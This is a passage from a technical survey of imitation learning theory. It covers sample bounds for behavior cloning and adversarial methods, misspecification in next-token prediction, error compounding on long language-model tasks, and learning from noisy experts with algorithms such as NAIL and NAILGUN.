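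3. It shifts the policy towards actions with high value under that function, repeats the last two operations many times, and averages the resulting policies.

At the end, no function in 𝒬 gives the expert an advantage of more than about ε/H at that step. This includes the true value function, so the loss over all H steps is at most about ε. Working through the steps in order matters because the states reached at one step depend only on the policies for earlier steps, which are already fixed.

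The guarantee requires H⁵R⁴ log A · log|𝒬|/ε⁴ expert answers, up to constants and further logarithms. Even if the total reward is at most 1, increasing H from 10 to 100 raises this number by a factor of 100,000. A variant called OVI+ reduces the number of answers to order H³R² log|𝒬|/ε² but still needs as many episodes as the original. Viano and colleagues leave open whether a horizon-free method exists for this setting. They also show that knowing the reward function is not enough, even with interaction, because knowing which states give reward does not reveal which actions lead to them.

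In experiments on four standard control tasks, the expert was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, and the learners' layers had between 2 and 64 units. Behavior cloning and DAgger both did well with 64 units but got worse as the learner shrank, while OVI did well even with 2. These tests used a simplified version of OVI with one policy for all steps. They support the claim about representation but provide no evidence about episode length, because they did not vary H.

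### Practice without answers

Often the learner can practise in the environment but cannot query the expert. Adversarial imitation learning uses this practice to match the expert's total reward under every reward function in some class ℛ. The learner repeatedly looks for a reward function under which the expert does much better, then improves its policy for that function.

Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, combine this with the maximum-likelihood method for learning transition models of Wang, Zhou and colleagues. They assume that transitions are the same at every step, that every reward function in ℛ pays at most 1 per episode, and that the model and reward classes contain the truth. The number of demonstrations is then of order

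log|ℛ| · (v/ε² + 1/ε),

where v is the largest variance of the expert's total reward under any function in ℛ. The number of practice episodes is of order 1/ε² times a factor that depends on the variance and on the sizes of the model and reward classes. Both numbers depend on H only through logarithms, so the method is nearly horizon-free.

Compared with behavior cloning, log|ℛ| replaces log|Π|. This helps if the task has few plausible goals but the expert's behavior is complicated. If ℛ contains only one function, the learner knows the reward and needs no demonstrations.

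Behavior cloning has the advantage when the expert is deterministic and the environment is random. It only has to match actions, whereas the adversarial method has to estimate the expert's total reward from episodes whose outcomes are partly random. With log|Π| = log|ℛ| = 5, v = 1/4 and ε = 0.01, behavior cloning needs about 500 demonstrations and the adversarial method about 13,000, ignoring constants. If log|Π| were 5,000, behavior cloning would need about 500,000 demonstrations.

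Li and colleagues also prove lower bounds and describe their method as optimal in the number of practice episodes when demonstrations are scarce. That condition is strict because the lower bound on practice episodes contains a factor of e^(−n), where n is the number of demonstrations. With 20 demonstrations, this makes the bound almost 500 million times smaller.

The experiments used three simulated robots with 64 demonstrations each. On a humanoid, the method earned 5,816 points, compared with 5,885 for the expert, 343 for behavior cloning and 2,014 for the better of two earlier adversarial methods. On the two simpler robots, it also did better than behavior cloning, but only about as well as the best earlier method. The experiments did not vary the episode length.

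*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, September 2026) obtained a faster rate for random experts by changing the objective. The method adds one penalty for policies that stray from a reference policy and another for large rewards in the adversarial search. If the penalty strengths are fixed, the regularised gap with K practice episodes and n demonstrations is of order 1/K + 1/n, up to logarithms.

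This is consistent with the lower bound of √(σ²/n), because that bound applies to the ordinary imitation gap. The penalties can change which policy is best, so a small regularised gap does not guarantee an equally small loss of reward. The result is also far from horizon-free. With rewards between −1 and 1 at every step, the required number of demonstrations grows in proportion to H, and the bound on practice episodes grows with H⁵.

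## What happens when the learner cannot represent the expert?

The guarantees for behavior cloning so far have assumed that the policy class Π contains the expert, but in practice it often does not. A small language model may lack the capacity to reproduce a larger one's output, and a robot that sees only camera images cannot fully copy an expert that knew the exact speed of every joint. Under such misspecification, the imitation gap may never fall to zero, however many demonstrations the learner gets. The natural target is then to do about as well as the best policy in Π. A learner that minimises log loss can miss even this target by a factor that grows with H.

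### Text as a sequence of actions

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. We can treat the prompt and the text so far as the state, and the next token as the action. The transition appends the token to the text, and H is the number of tokens. Next-token prediction, the standard way to train language models, maximises the sum of the log-probabilities of the recorded tokens, each given the text before it. This is the same as minimising log loss over recorded trajectories, so next-token prediction is behavior cloning.

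If Π contains the source of the text, the horizon-free theorem of Foster and colleagues applies. If it does not, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that even when the best model in Π is within a squared Hellinger distance of ε² from the source, minimizing log loss can select a model at a squared distance of order min(1, ε²H), even with unlimited data.

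### Two imperfect models

In a version of their example, the learner has only two models to choose from. Suppose 20% of the questions a help desk receives are about refunds, 0.1% are in Welsh, and the rest are ordinary. The expert has one fixed answer of H tokens to each kind of question. The "rare-failure" model answers perfectly except in Welsh, where it gives each correct token a probability of 0.1. The "frequent-slip" model answers perfectly except on refunds, where it gets the first token wrong with probability 0.2 and then continues correctly.

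| | Rare-failure model | Frequent-slip model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 0.1% | 4% |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.002 | 0.042 |
| Average log loss, H = 10 | 0.023 | 0.045 |
| Average log loss, H = 100 | 0.23 | 0.045 |
| Average log loss, H = 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.045 |

The rare-failure model is much better for any H. But log loss adds a penalty for every improbable token in an answer, even though the answer can be wrong only once. Once answers reach 20 tokens, the penalties for the Welsh answers outweigh those for all the refund answers, so minimising log loss selects the frequent-slip model.

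The possible damage grows with H. Minimising log loss still selects the frequent-slip model if refund questions make up less than about 1% × H of the total. At H = 50, they could be half of all questions, and the selected model would get about 10% of answers wrong instead of 0.1%. Rohatgi and colleagues let the share grow with H in this way to obtain the order ε²H.

If the rare-failure model gave the correct Welsh tokens zero probability, a single Welsh question in the training data would make its log loss infinite, and the learner would reject it in favour of almost any alternative. Foster and colleagues proved that log loss is safe if the best model is close to the expert in chi-squared divergence, which is enormous when a model gives a tiny probability to something the expert does. For the rare-failure model at H = 100, this divergence is about 10⁹⁷, so their bound does not help here.

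### The approximation factor

Rohatgi and colleagues measure the damage by an approximation factor C, defined by a guarantee of the form

D²(learned policy) ≤ C · (lowest D² in the class) + statistical error,

where D is the Hellinger distance from the expert's trajectories and the statistical error vanishes as n grows. A factor of C can multiply the part of the imitation gap that comes from misspecification by C if the expert is deterministic, and by √C if it acts at random. If C does not depend on H, long episodes do not amplify a given amount of misspecification.

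For log loss, C is at most of order H log W/δ. Here δ is the permitted failure probability, and W is the largest ratio between the probabilities that the expert and a model in the class give to the same action. In the help-desk example, W is 10.

The 1/δ factor comes from the chance of drawing an unlucky sample. Suppose only one question in 10,000 is in Welsh and H = 100, so that the rare-failure model also has the lower log loss on average. A training set of 500 conversations has about a 5% chance of containing a Welsh question. That one answer would add 230 to the rare-failure model's loss, compared with about 22 for the other model's slips on 100 refund questions. The learner therefore selects the wrong model in about one training run in 20.

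Rohatgi and colleagues remove the 1/δ by splitting the data into several parts, about eight for δ = 0.05. The learner trains a separate policy on each part in one half, then uses the other half to choose among these policies with a less sensitive test. They can also remove W if the learner knows the probability that the expert gave to each recorded token, as it may when a small model learns from a large one. The learner mixes a tiny fraction of the expert's probability into its own, which keeps the penalty for any token finite. Neither change removes the factor of H.

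### A constant factor is possible

The less sensitive test is the ρ-estimator, a method that Baraud and Birgé developed in statistics. It compares every policy in the class with every other. If x is the ratio of the probabilities that two policies give to a recorded trajectory, the score for that trajectory is

τ(x) = (√(1/x) − 1)/(√(1/x) + 1),

which always lies between −1 and 1. The method selects the policy whose total score against its strongest rival is lowest.

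On average, 1,000 help-desk conversations include one Welsh question, which adds almost 1 to the rare-failure model's score against the frequent-slip model. Each of the 200 refund questions subtracts 0.056, so the total is about −10 and the ρ-estimator selects the rare-failure model. The length of the answers makes almost no difference, because a completely failed answer adds at most 1.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this method achieves a constant C for any policy class. The demonstrations therefore contain enough information to avoid the factor of H. The constants in their proof are large, with C equal to 68 and a statistical error of about 272 log(4|Π|/δ)/n. Computation is the greater obstacle, because the learner must search for a policy and its strongest competing policy at the same time, using products of H probability ratios.

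The search is simpler if the learner knows the expert's probabilities. The learner can then average the model's and the expert's probabilities for each whole trajectory and minimise the negative logarithm of that average. If the model gives a trajectory zero probability, the loss is only log 2, or about 0.69, higher than if the model matched the expert's probability. This also gives a constant C, but averaging the probabilities token by token does not, because the penalties for H tokens can add up. Rohatgi and colleagues know of no efficient way to minimise the whole-trajectory loss either, even for simple models.

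### The next-token barrier

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no other loss function for individual tokens can avoid a factor of order H in general. Their theorem covers any learner that chooses its rule for step h using only its own earlier rules and the expert's rules up to that step. The result holds even if the learner knows those expert rules exactly, so more data would not help. The proof treats learning as a game in which the learner must commit to each rule before it sees whether that rule fits the expert's later behavior. The theorem applies even to forward training, the interactive method that learns one step at a time.

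The theorem has two limitations. First, it is most meaningful for classes with a separate rule for every step, whereas language models share parameters across steps. Second, the best policy in the hard example is very close to the expert, at a squared distance of 2^(−H). For H = 30, that is about one part in a billion, so even 30 times that distance is negligible. The example with three kinds of prompt avoids the second limitation but applies only to log loss.

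### What efficient algorithms can achieve

To study computation, Rohatgi and colleagues use a simplified language model. It computes d fixed features of the text and a candidate next token, and gives the token a probability proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of these features. The learner adjusts only the weights, as when training only the last layer of a neural network. Log loss is easy to minimise for these models, and minimising it with the split data gives a factor of roughly H in polynomial time.

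Achieving a much smaller factor would require solving learning parity with noise, a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. Each example consists of random bits and a label indicating whether a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones. Some labels are wrong, and the task is to find the subset. Rohatgi and colleagues spread this faint signal over the H tokens of a text, so that each token on its own looks almost random.

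If the cryptographic assumption holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a constant factor, or even a fixed power of log H, when d is at least H. The result does not rule out a factor such as √H, and it does not cover learners that know the expert's probabilities.

For texts made of only two tokens, a learner can trade computing time for accuracy. It divides the text into chunks of K tokens and applies a relaxed version of the ρ-estimator to each chunk. A failed chunk then counts once instead of K times, so the factor falls from H to about H/K. The running time is polynomial for a fixed K but grows exponentially with K. With H = 1,000 and K = 10, the factor is about 100, but the bound on running time is about e¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴³, even without constants and logarithms.

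| Method or limit | Approximation factor | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| ρ-estimator | Constant | Impractical in general |
| Log loss with split data | H log W | Efficient for the simplified model |
| Chunks of K tokens, two-token alphabet | H/K | Exponential in K |
| Any step-by-step learner | At least order H in the worst case | Limit holds regardless of computing power |
| Any polynomial-time algorithm | More than any power of log H | Under the cryptographic assumption |

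### Changing the measure of error

Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, obtain what looks like the opposite result. They measure error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(P/P̂) over the expert's texts, where P and P̂ are the probabilities that the expert and the model give to a text. Up to constants, they prove that a learner minimising log loss satisfies

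KL(learned) ≤ (1 + η) · (lowest KL in the class) + ((1 + η)²/η) · (HG + 1) · log(|Π|/δ)/n

for any η > 0, if all steps share one rule. G is the largest possible value of log(P/P̂) for a single token. The first term has no factor of H, while the second, the statistical error, grows in proportion to H.

Both results can hold because log loss and KL divergence rank models identically. For a deterministic expert they are equal, so the log losses in the help-desk table are also KL divergences. At H = 100, the frequent-slip model has the lowest KL divergence in the class, so minimizing log loss selects it and the approximation factor for KL is 1. The selected model's squared Hellinger distance is 0.042, which is 21 times the lowest in the class, 0.002.

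A horizon-free factor in KL is also a poor guide to how errors grow, because the lowest KL in the class can itself grow with H. If the class contained only the rare-failure model, the KL would rise from 0.23 at H = 100 to 2.3 at H = 1,000, even though the share of wrong answers would stay at 0.1%.

Xu and colleagues describe the factor of H in the Hellinger analysis as an artefact of the metric. They prefer KL because it moves the dependence on H into the statistical error, which more data can reduce. However, the selected model still gets 4% of answers wrong when 0.1% was possible, regardless of the amount of data.

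A rare prompt shows why the statistical error in KL grows with H. Suppose a prompt appears with probability 1/n, and two models in the class differ only in their answers to it. One makes each answer token "yes" with probability 0.9, the other with probability 0.1, and one of them is the expert. Like the unfamiliar machine in the lower bound for dense rewards, this prompt may well be missing from the demonstrations, so the learner has to guess. If it guesses wrong, the squared Hellinger distance on that prompt is at most 2 for any answer length, but the KL divergence is 1.76 per token. The average KL error is therefore at least of order H/n, even though all steps share one rule and the class contains the expert.

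*Autoregressive Learning under Joint KL Analysis*, a 2025 workshop abstract by the same researchers, reported a statistical error of at least order H² for any learner that must return a policy from the class, including one that minimises log loss. The 2026 paper reduces this to order H, up to logarithms, if the steps either share one rule or have entirely separate ones. The H² bound now applies only to classes that link the steps in some other way.

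### Robots that see less than their expert

In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of episode length in a setting where misspecification is likely. They trained experts to control a simulated walker, dog and humanoid using the full physical state, while the imitators had to act based on only the last three observations. This approach is common in robotics because a simulator can provide information during training that the real robot will not have.

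Song and colleagues varied the episode length H from 50 to 450 steps and scaled the rewards to total at most 1. The imitation gap of behavior cloning grew strongly with H. It grew more slowly with DAgger, which queries the expert on the states the imitator reaches. Foster and colleagues had found little dependence on H in similar tasks when the policy class could represent the expert. Song and colleagues conclude that misspecification, rather than a shortage of demonstrations, may be the more fundamental source of the growth.

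The comparison supports this explanation but does not rule out others. The two sets of experiments used different training procedures. Song and colleagues also trained their imitators with squared error on continuous actions, and the log-loss theorems do not apply to that setting. A cleaner test would give some imitators the full state and change nothing else.

Misspecification can also grow with H even when the learning method does not amplify it. Song and colleagues construct an environment in which each observation is misleading with probability δ and earlier observations reveal nothing about the current state. Even the best possible imitator is at a total variation distance of order min(1, δH) from the expert. If δ is 0.001 and every misleading observation causes a wrong action, the imitator departs from the expert in 5% of 50-step episodes and 36% of 450-step ones. If the state instead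 changes deterministically, earlier observations help identify it, and an imitator with unlimited memory can keep the total error at order δ for any H.

Choosing a different expert can reduce the mismatch. In further tests, Song and colleagues added random noise to the robots' motors. Some experts trained with more noise than the imitators would face took actions that were easier to predict from the observations. Their imitators earned more reward than imitators of the expert trained for the actual noise level, by a large margin for the humanoid and a small one for the dog. The advantage disappeared when the motors had no noise.

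### A constant chance of error per token

According to a well-known argument, language models must fail on long texts however they are trained. If each token is wrong with probability e, a text of H tokens is free of errors with probability (1 − e)^H, which falls exponentially with H. This probability halves about every 70 tokens when e = 1% and about every 700 when e = 0.1%. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, traces the best-known version of the argument to the computer scientist Yann LeCun.

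The calculation is correct if e is the same for every token, errors are independent, and the model can never recover from an error, but each of these assumptions can be false.

Training on long texts can reduce the per-step error rate e. In the earlier example of a deterministic expert and 1,000 demonstrations, the chance of any error in a whole episode is at most about 1.7% for every H. If that chance is spread evenly across the steps, e is about 0.00017 at H = 100 and 0.000017 at H = 1,000, so (1 − e)^H is about 98.3% in both cases. The argument is stronger under misspecification, as with the robot that has misleading observations, because training may then be unable to reduce e below some positive level.

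Whether errors are independent matters because they may cluster, as training mistakes can. With an average of one error per 1,000 tokens, 37% of 1,000-token texts contain no errors if errors are independent, but 90% contain none if a tenth of the texts contain ten errors each.

Recovery changes the result even more. Suppose a model goes off track with probability 0.01 per token and, once off track, returns with probability 0.1 per token. In a sufficiently long text, the chance that it is on track at the end is about 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or 91%. Without recovery, it would be 0.004% after 1,000 tokens. Miranda suggests comparing this kind of model with the exponential formula on systems that can check their own work, for example with software that verifies each step of a proof, but reports no data. Recovery matters only if the task tolerates temporary errors or lets the system delete them, because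 getting back on track does not remove the errors already in the text.

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) distinguishes errors that build up as a model generates text from failures to learn in the first place, which can look similar. During training, the model always sees the correct preceding tokens and may use them as a shortcut to predict the next one. It can then fit the training data without learning to plan an answer. On a simple planning task, two kinds of neural network failed completely for this reason, although the task was easy to learn by other means.

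### How long language models can follow a plan

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured how accuracy changes with task length. They gave language models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so a model can fail only by executing a known procedure incorrectly.

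All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. If accuracy had stayed at 99%, a model would have completed 15 turns without an error 86% of the time. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best performer in this test, fell below 50% within 15 turns when it had to answer without intermediate reasoning. Accuracy per turn declined during the task, so the exponential formula, applied to first-turn accuracy, overestimated performance here.

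To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors. Even when the history had no errors, accuracy was lower on turn 100 than on the first turn, which suggests that the models have difficulty with long inputs. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Seeing what appeared to be their own mistakes made the models more likely to make new ones, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. This is a form of compounding error, since a correct demonstration would not contain a history full of mistakes.

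Larger models coped better with long inputs. Three with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect on turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but they remained vulnerable to errors in it. Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show this vulnerability, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because reinforcement learning had trained these models to succeed at a task instead of continuing a text, or because their earlier reasoning was no longer in the input. Removing old turns from the input helped models that did not reason, but asking them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

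In another test, the models received many words at once and had to return the final sum. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps without writing out its reasoning, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, completed more than 100. The table gives the longest sums that four leading models of 2025 completed with at least 80% accuracy. The last column gives the error rate per step that would produce this result if errors were independent, equally likely at every step and impossible to correct.

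| Model | Steps | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude-4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

Under the same assumptions, halving the error rate doubles the length of task a model can complete. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks like a small gain on a short test, but it increases the length at which the model succeeds half the time from 69 steps to 693.

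Newer models have replaced all four, so the figures do not show how long a task current models can complete. The implied error rates are also only rough, because a model that reasons can correct a mistake before it answers and can add up a long list in separate parts. A task in which every step depends on the previous result would be a harder test.

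## What happens when the demonstrations contain mistakes?

Behavior cloning aims to perform as well as the expert in the recordings. If that expert sometimes makes mistakes, a perfect copy makes them just as often. For example, human text contains typos, and a language model that samples its tokens at random occasionally picks a wrong one even when it assigns a much higher probability to the right one. Sriraman and colleagues study how many episodes a learner needs to match the expert as it would perform without these mistakes.

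In their model, a clean expert π chooses an action at each step, but with probability η a noise distribution ν supplies the action instead. The noisy expert therefore takes action a with probability

(1 − η) · π(a) + η · ν(a).

The environment responds to the action actually taken, so one mistake can change every later state. The learner sees only the noisy behavior, but its imitation gap measures how far it falls short of the clean expert. The policy class contains the clean expert, and for now the learner knows both η and ν.

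### Recordings that end too early

Suppose a robot has to cross a narrow bridge in H − 1 steps and then press the correct one of two switches. The learner already knows how to cross but not which switch to press. In the recordings, noise pushes the expert off the bridge with probability 0.05 per step, which ends the attempt. Only 0.6% of the recordings reach the switches when H = 100, and about one in 130 billion when H = 500. The learner crosses safely every time, so it faces the choice in every episode, and pressing the wrong switch loses the entire reward.

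Sriraman and colleagues use such an environment to prove that the number of demonstrations needed by any method that learns only from recordings grows like (1 − η)^(−(H+1)), even if the expert is deterministic and the class has only two policies.

Their upper bound nearly matches. The natural method selects the policy whose noisy version gives the recordings the highest probability. As with a clean expert, this brings the noisy version within a squared Hellinger distance of about log(|Π|/δ)/n of the noisy expert. But the distance between the clean policies can be much larger. For a deterministic expert, the bound on it is of order

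(1 − η)^(−(H+2)) · log(|Π|/δ)/n.

For η = 0.05, the first factor is about 190 at H = 100 and about 1.5 × 10¹¹ at H = 500. It depends mainly on ηH, the average number of slips per episode. The factor is about three at an average of one slip per episode, and each additional slip roughly triples it.

The exponential growth also requires mistakes with lasting consequences. If an operator occasionally repairs a machine in good condition or leaves a worn one unrepaired for a day, the recordings still show both states many times, and the correct action is the most frequent one in each.

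### Asking along the learner's own path

A learner that can query the noisy expert can cross the bridge itself and ask which switch to choose at the far end. If the noise is equally likely to pick either switch, the expert names the right one with probability 0.975, so a few episodes are enough for any H. The noise now affects only the expert's answer, not the next state. DAgger uses such queries to deal with the learner's mistakes, and here they deal with the expert's mistakes as well.

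The general bound uses two distributions over the states the learner reaches and the answers given there. The noisy expert gives the answers in one, and the noisy version of the learner's policy gives them in the other. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the squared Hellinger distance between the clean expert and the learner is at most a constant times (1 + ηκ)/(1 − η)² times the squared Hellinger distance between these two distributions. The quantity κ describes the noise and equals 1 for deterministic policies. For those policies, (1 + ηκ)/(1 − η)² is about 1.16 at η = 0.05, whatever the episode length.

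For language models, this kind of training is called on-policy distillation. A student model writes a text, and a teacher model evaluates each token given the student's preceding text. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the most common version scores only the token that the student sampled. The loss is log(p/q), where p and q are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for that token. For p = 0.5 and q = 0.05, it is 2.3. On average, this loss equals the reverse KL divergence, which weights differences by the student's probabilities. The forward KL divergence weights them by the teacher's, and a student can minimise it by learning to predict tokens that the teacher samples.

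### Rare actions that look like noise

The number κ matters when the expert acts at random. It is the smallest number for which ν(a) ≤ κ · (π(a) + π′(a)) for every action a that the expert π or a competing policy π′ might take. Sriraman and colleagues call this condition κ-domination. It gives no useful bound when noise often produces an action that both policies rarely take.

Suppose the expert never takes a certain action and a competing policy takes it with probability 0.001. Suppose also that noise replaces 5% of actions (η = 0.05) and picks this action in half of those cases. The squared Hellinger distance is 0.001 between the clean policies and about 0.000009 between the noisy versions. In this example κ is 500.

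Long episodes can make this problem worse even for an interactive learner. Suppose the expert goes straight except for a turn it takes on average 0.1 times per episode, and the learner has to find out whether that turn is left or right. Noise adds spurious left and right turns to the expert's answers equally often, about 1.25 of each per episode at H = 100 and 12.5 of each at H = 1,000. The genuine excess in one direction stays near 0.1 per episode, while the variance of the difference between left and right counts grows tenfold, so the learner needs about ten times as many episodes.

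Sriraman and colleagues use such an example to derive a lower bound of order ηH/((1 − η)²ε²) episodes. Interaction therefore removes the exponential growth, but in the worst case the number of episodes still grows linearly with H. In the hard example, κ is about H/ε, so a bound on κ that does not grow with H excludes this example.

### The NAIL algorithm

Sriraman and colleagues propose an algorithm called NAIL (Noise-robust Aggregation for Imitation Learning), which works as follows:

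1. It gives every policy in Π the same weight.
2. It runs the weighted average of the policies for one episode.
3. It asks the noisy expert for an action in every state of that episode.
4. For each policy, it computes the probability that the policy's noisy version would give all H answers, takes the H-th root, and multiplies the policy's weight by the result.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for n episodes and returns one of the n averages at random.

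The H-th root ensures that the averaged policy, which mixes action probabilities separately at every step, predicts the answers well enough for the proof. It also slows learning, because each episode changes the weights less. The expected squared Hellinger distance from the clean expert is at most of order

(H/(1 − η)) · √(log|Π|/n),

so reaching a distance of ε takes about H² log|Π|/((1 − η)²ε²) episodes. This holds for any known noise, without a bound on κ, and exceeds the lower bound by a factor of about H.

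A second algorithm, NEIL, tests the policies one by one. It runs a policy for several episodes, collects the expert's answers, and discards the policy if another one explains them much better. With κ-domination, this takes on the order of

((1 + ηκ)/(1 − η)²) · |Π| log(|Π|/δ)/ε

episodes, which is horizon-free if κ does not grow with H. However, the number of episodes is proportional to |Π| instead of log|Π|, because every policy needs its own test. Without a bound on κ, NEIL's requirement grows linearly with H, which is the best possible rate, but it still has the factor of |Π|. Whether a method can be horizon-free under κ-domination and also depend only on log|Π| remains open.

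### Unknown noise

A learner that does not know the noise may be unable to identify the clean expert. An expert who always intends the right action but slips 10% of the time can behave exactly like one who chooses at random 5% of the time and slips somewhat less often. Sriraman and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by assuming that the clean expert is deterministic, that the noise rate η is at most α, and that the noise never gives a single action a probability above ρ. If α(1 + ρ) < 1, the right action is always more likely than any particular wrong one. With ρ = 0.01, α can be as high as 0.99.

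NAILGUN, the algorithm for this case, plays the action in each state whose supporting policies have the most total weight. After the episode, it multiplies each policy's weight by √((1 − α)/(αρ)) for every answer that policy predicted correctly. With α = 0.2 and ρ = 0.01, the factor is 20 per answer.

When NAILGUN plays a wrong action, policies that err somewhere in the episode hold at least half of the total weight. On average, each loses at least a fixed fraction of its weight relative to the clean expert. Such mistakes cannot happen often, for the same reason that a majority vote makes few mistakes when learning chains of thought. With a million policies and these values of α and ρ, the expected number of episodes that contain any mistake is at most 38, however long the episodes are. The number of episodes needed is of order log|Π|/((1 − α(1 + ρ))²ε), which is horizon-free.

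The table compares the bounds, ignoring constants, when the expert is deterministic, η = α = 0.05, ρ = 0.01, there are a million policies, and the squared Hellinger distance is ε = 0.1.

| Method | Noise known? | Growth with H | H = 100 | H = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | Yes | Exponential | 26,000 | 2 × 10¹³ |
| NAIL | Yes | H² | 15 million | 380 million |
| NEIL | Yes | None | 160 million | 160 million |
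| NAILGUN | No | None | 150 | 150 |

NAIL's guarantee is better than the guarantee for recordings only beyond about 260 steps. NAILGUN is given the least information about the noise but has the best guarantee in both columns, because it makes use of the expert being deterministic.

### Adding 31 numbers

Sriraman and colleagues tested these ideas by training small neural networks to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the running total after each number. A nearly perfect network served as the clean expert. In the noisy version, each total had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random digit from 0 to 6, which could be correct by chance. After the first wrong total, all later ones were random. Only about 0.29% of the recorded chains contained no error.

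The experiments used gradient descent instead of NAIL's weights. The NAIL versions differed from standard on-policy distillation in that the student always wrote its most likely token instead of sampling. Behavior cloning learned fastest without noise. With noise, both NAIL versions (forward and reverse KL) reached perfect accuracy, while behavior cloning and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing, even after more than a million expert trajectories.

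Interaction alone was therefore not enough. In this task, the expert's answers also become random once the student writes a wrong total, so a student that samples its tokens soon gets useless feedback. Low sampling temperatures still worked, but higher ones hurt the NAIL versions as well.

Further tests varied the chain length from 3 to 31 numbers and the noise from 0 to 20%. The NAIL versions were stable throughout, but behavior cloning got worse when chains were long and noise was frequent. A little noise sometimes helped behavior cloning, possibly by showing the learner more varied situations.

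The failure of behavior cloning fits the theory, but missing information probably does not fully explain it. About 19% of the recorded totals still follow a correct chain, and the same addition rule applies at every step. In principle, a learner could find the rule from the early totals and apply it to the later ones. Gradient descent may have failed to find the rule because most of the training targets were random.

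### Word problems

The second test used GSM-8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems. The teacher and student were Gemma 3 models with 1 billion and 270 million parameters, respectively. To represent the clean expert, the teacher sampled at temperature 1, which uses the model's own probabilities, and solved 59.89% of the problems. To represent the noisy expert, it sampled at temperature 4, which reduces odds of 10,000 to 1 between two tokens to 10 to 1, and it solved none.

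The student initially solved 9.09%. With the temperature-4 teacher, behavior cloning and standard on-policy distillation reduced this to about zero. The main text describes only the reverse-KL version of NAIL as effective, while the appendix reports that both versions raised the student above 9.09%. Either way, a student improved by learning from a teacher whose answers were all wrong. This is possible because a high temperature does not change which token the teacher assigns the highest probability.

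This test departs from the theory because the small student probably cannot represent the large teacher. Even at temperature 1, all the interactive methods did much better than behavior cloning, and the forward-KL versions reached roughly 40%. Misspecification may explain much of that advantage. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) also examines the role of realizability, not just the horizon. A test with a student and teacher of the same size would better separate the two explanations.

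### When the teacher itself is the target

Recordings look much better if the student only has to match the teacher as it is, including its slips. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, analyse this problem for students that may be unable to represent the teacher. They assume that no student policy is more than e^B times as likely as the teacher to produce any trajectory. If the recordings include the teacher's probability for each recorded action, a learner can then achieve a reverse KL divergence of order

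B · (lowest divergence in the class + log(|Π|/δ)/n).

An interactive learner that sees the teacher's probabilities for all actions can do equally well, but no better in general. If it sees only the probability of the action it chose, as in the most common form of on-policy distillation, it may need many more episodes. Suppose the teacher strongly prefers one of 1,000 tokens. A student that tries tokens one at a time may need hundreds of attempts to find it, whereas a single recording would probably show it. NAIL avoids this difficulty in theory because the expert responds with its own action.

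The bound does not contain the horizon H, but Liu and colleagues warn that B can grow with H. If, at every step, a student can be 10% more likely than the teacher to take the recorded action, B is about 10 at H = 100 and 95 at H = 1,000.

They also show that common training objectives can get stuck when the student cannot represent the teacher. A bad policy may often visit states that a good policy would handle badly but almost never reach. The good policy then looks worse when measured on the bad policy's trajectories, so training never switches to it. Their algorithm fixes this by giving less weight to states that the policy being evaluated would rarely reach. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) likewise treats fresh student texts as a design choice and finds that student texts collected in advance often work better.

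*Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that the noisy-expert model does not explain why on-policy distillation is often unstable in practice, especially on long texts. The paper studies students that learn from several teachers. Minimising forward KL gives the ordinary average of the teachers' distributions, while minimising reverse KL gives their geometric mean, rescaled to sum to 1.

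Suppose a question has two possible answers. One teacher gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, and another gives each answer 0.5. The ordinary average gives the right answer 0.75, and the normalized geometric mean gives it 0.91. If the second teacher instead gives the right answer only 0.0001, the ordinary average is still 0.50, but the normalized geometric mean falls to 0.09.

The geometric mean of the teachers' distributions over whole texts also depends on how much the teachers agree about later tokens. In the earlier example with the teacher that knows nothing, suppose each of the two answers is the first token of a longer text. Suppose also that the teachers agree completely about what follows the wrong token, but disagree about what follows the right one enough to reduce the right token's relative weight by 5% per further token. The right token's probability then falls from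 0.91 to 0.86 with 10 further tokens and to 0.06 with 100.

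## Why do continuous actions bring compounding errors back?

Most guarantees for imitation compare the probabilities that the expert and the learner give to the same actions. This works for tokens or button presses, but a robot's actions are usually real numbers, such as the force at a joint, and a learner almost never reproduces a real number exactly. The learner's performance then depends on how large its errors are and whether the robot's motion shrinks or magnifies them. In the worst case, the errors grow exponentially with the episode length H, even if the expert is deterministic and the robot is stable when left alone.

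### Close is not equal

Suppose an expert always pushes with a force of 0.500 and a copy always pushes with a force of 0.501. They disagree at every step, so the squared Hellinger distance between their trajectory distributions is 2, the maximum. The distance would be the same if the copy pushed at full force in the wrong direction. The earlier bound on the imitation gap was R times the chance of disagreement. That chance is now 1, so the bound equals the entire reward and holds for any copy, however bad.

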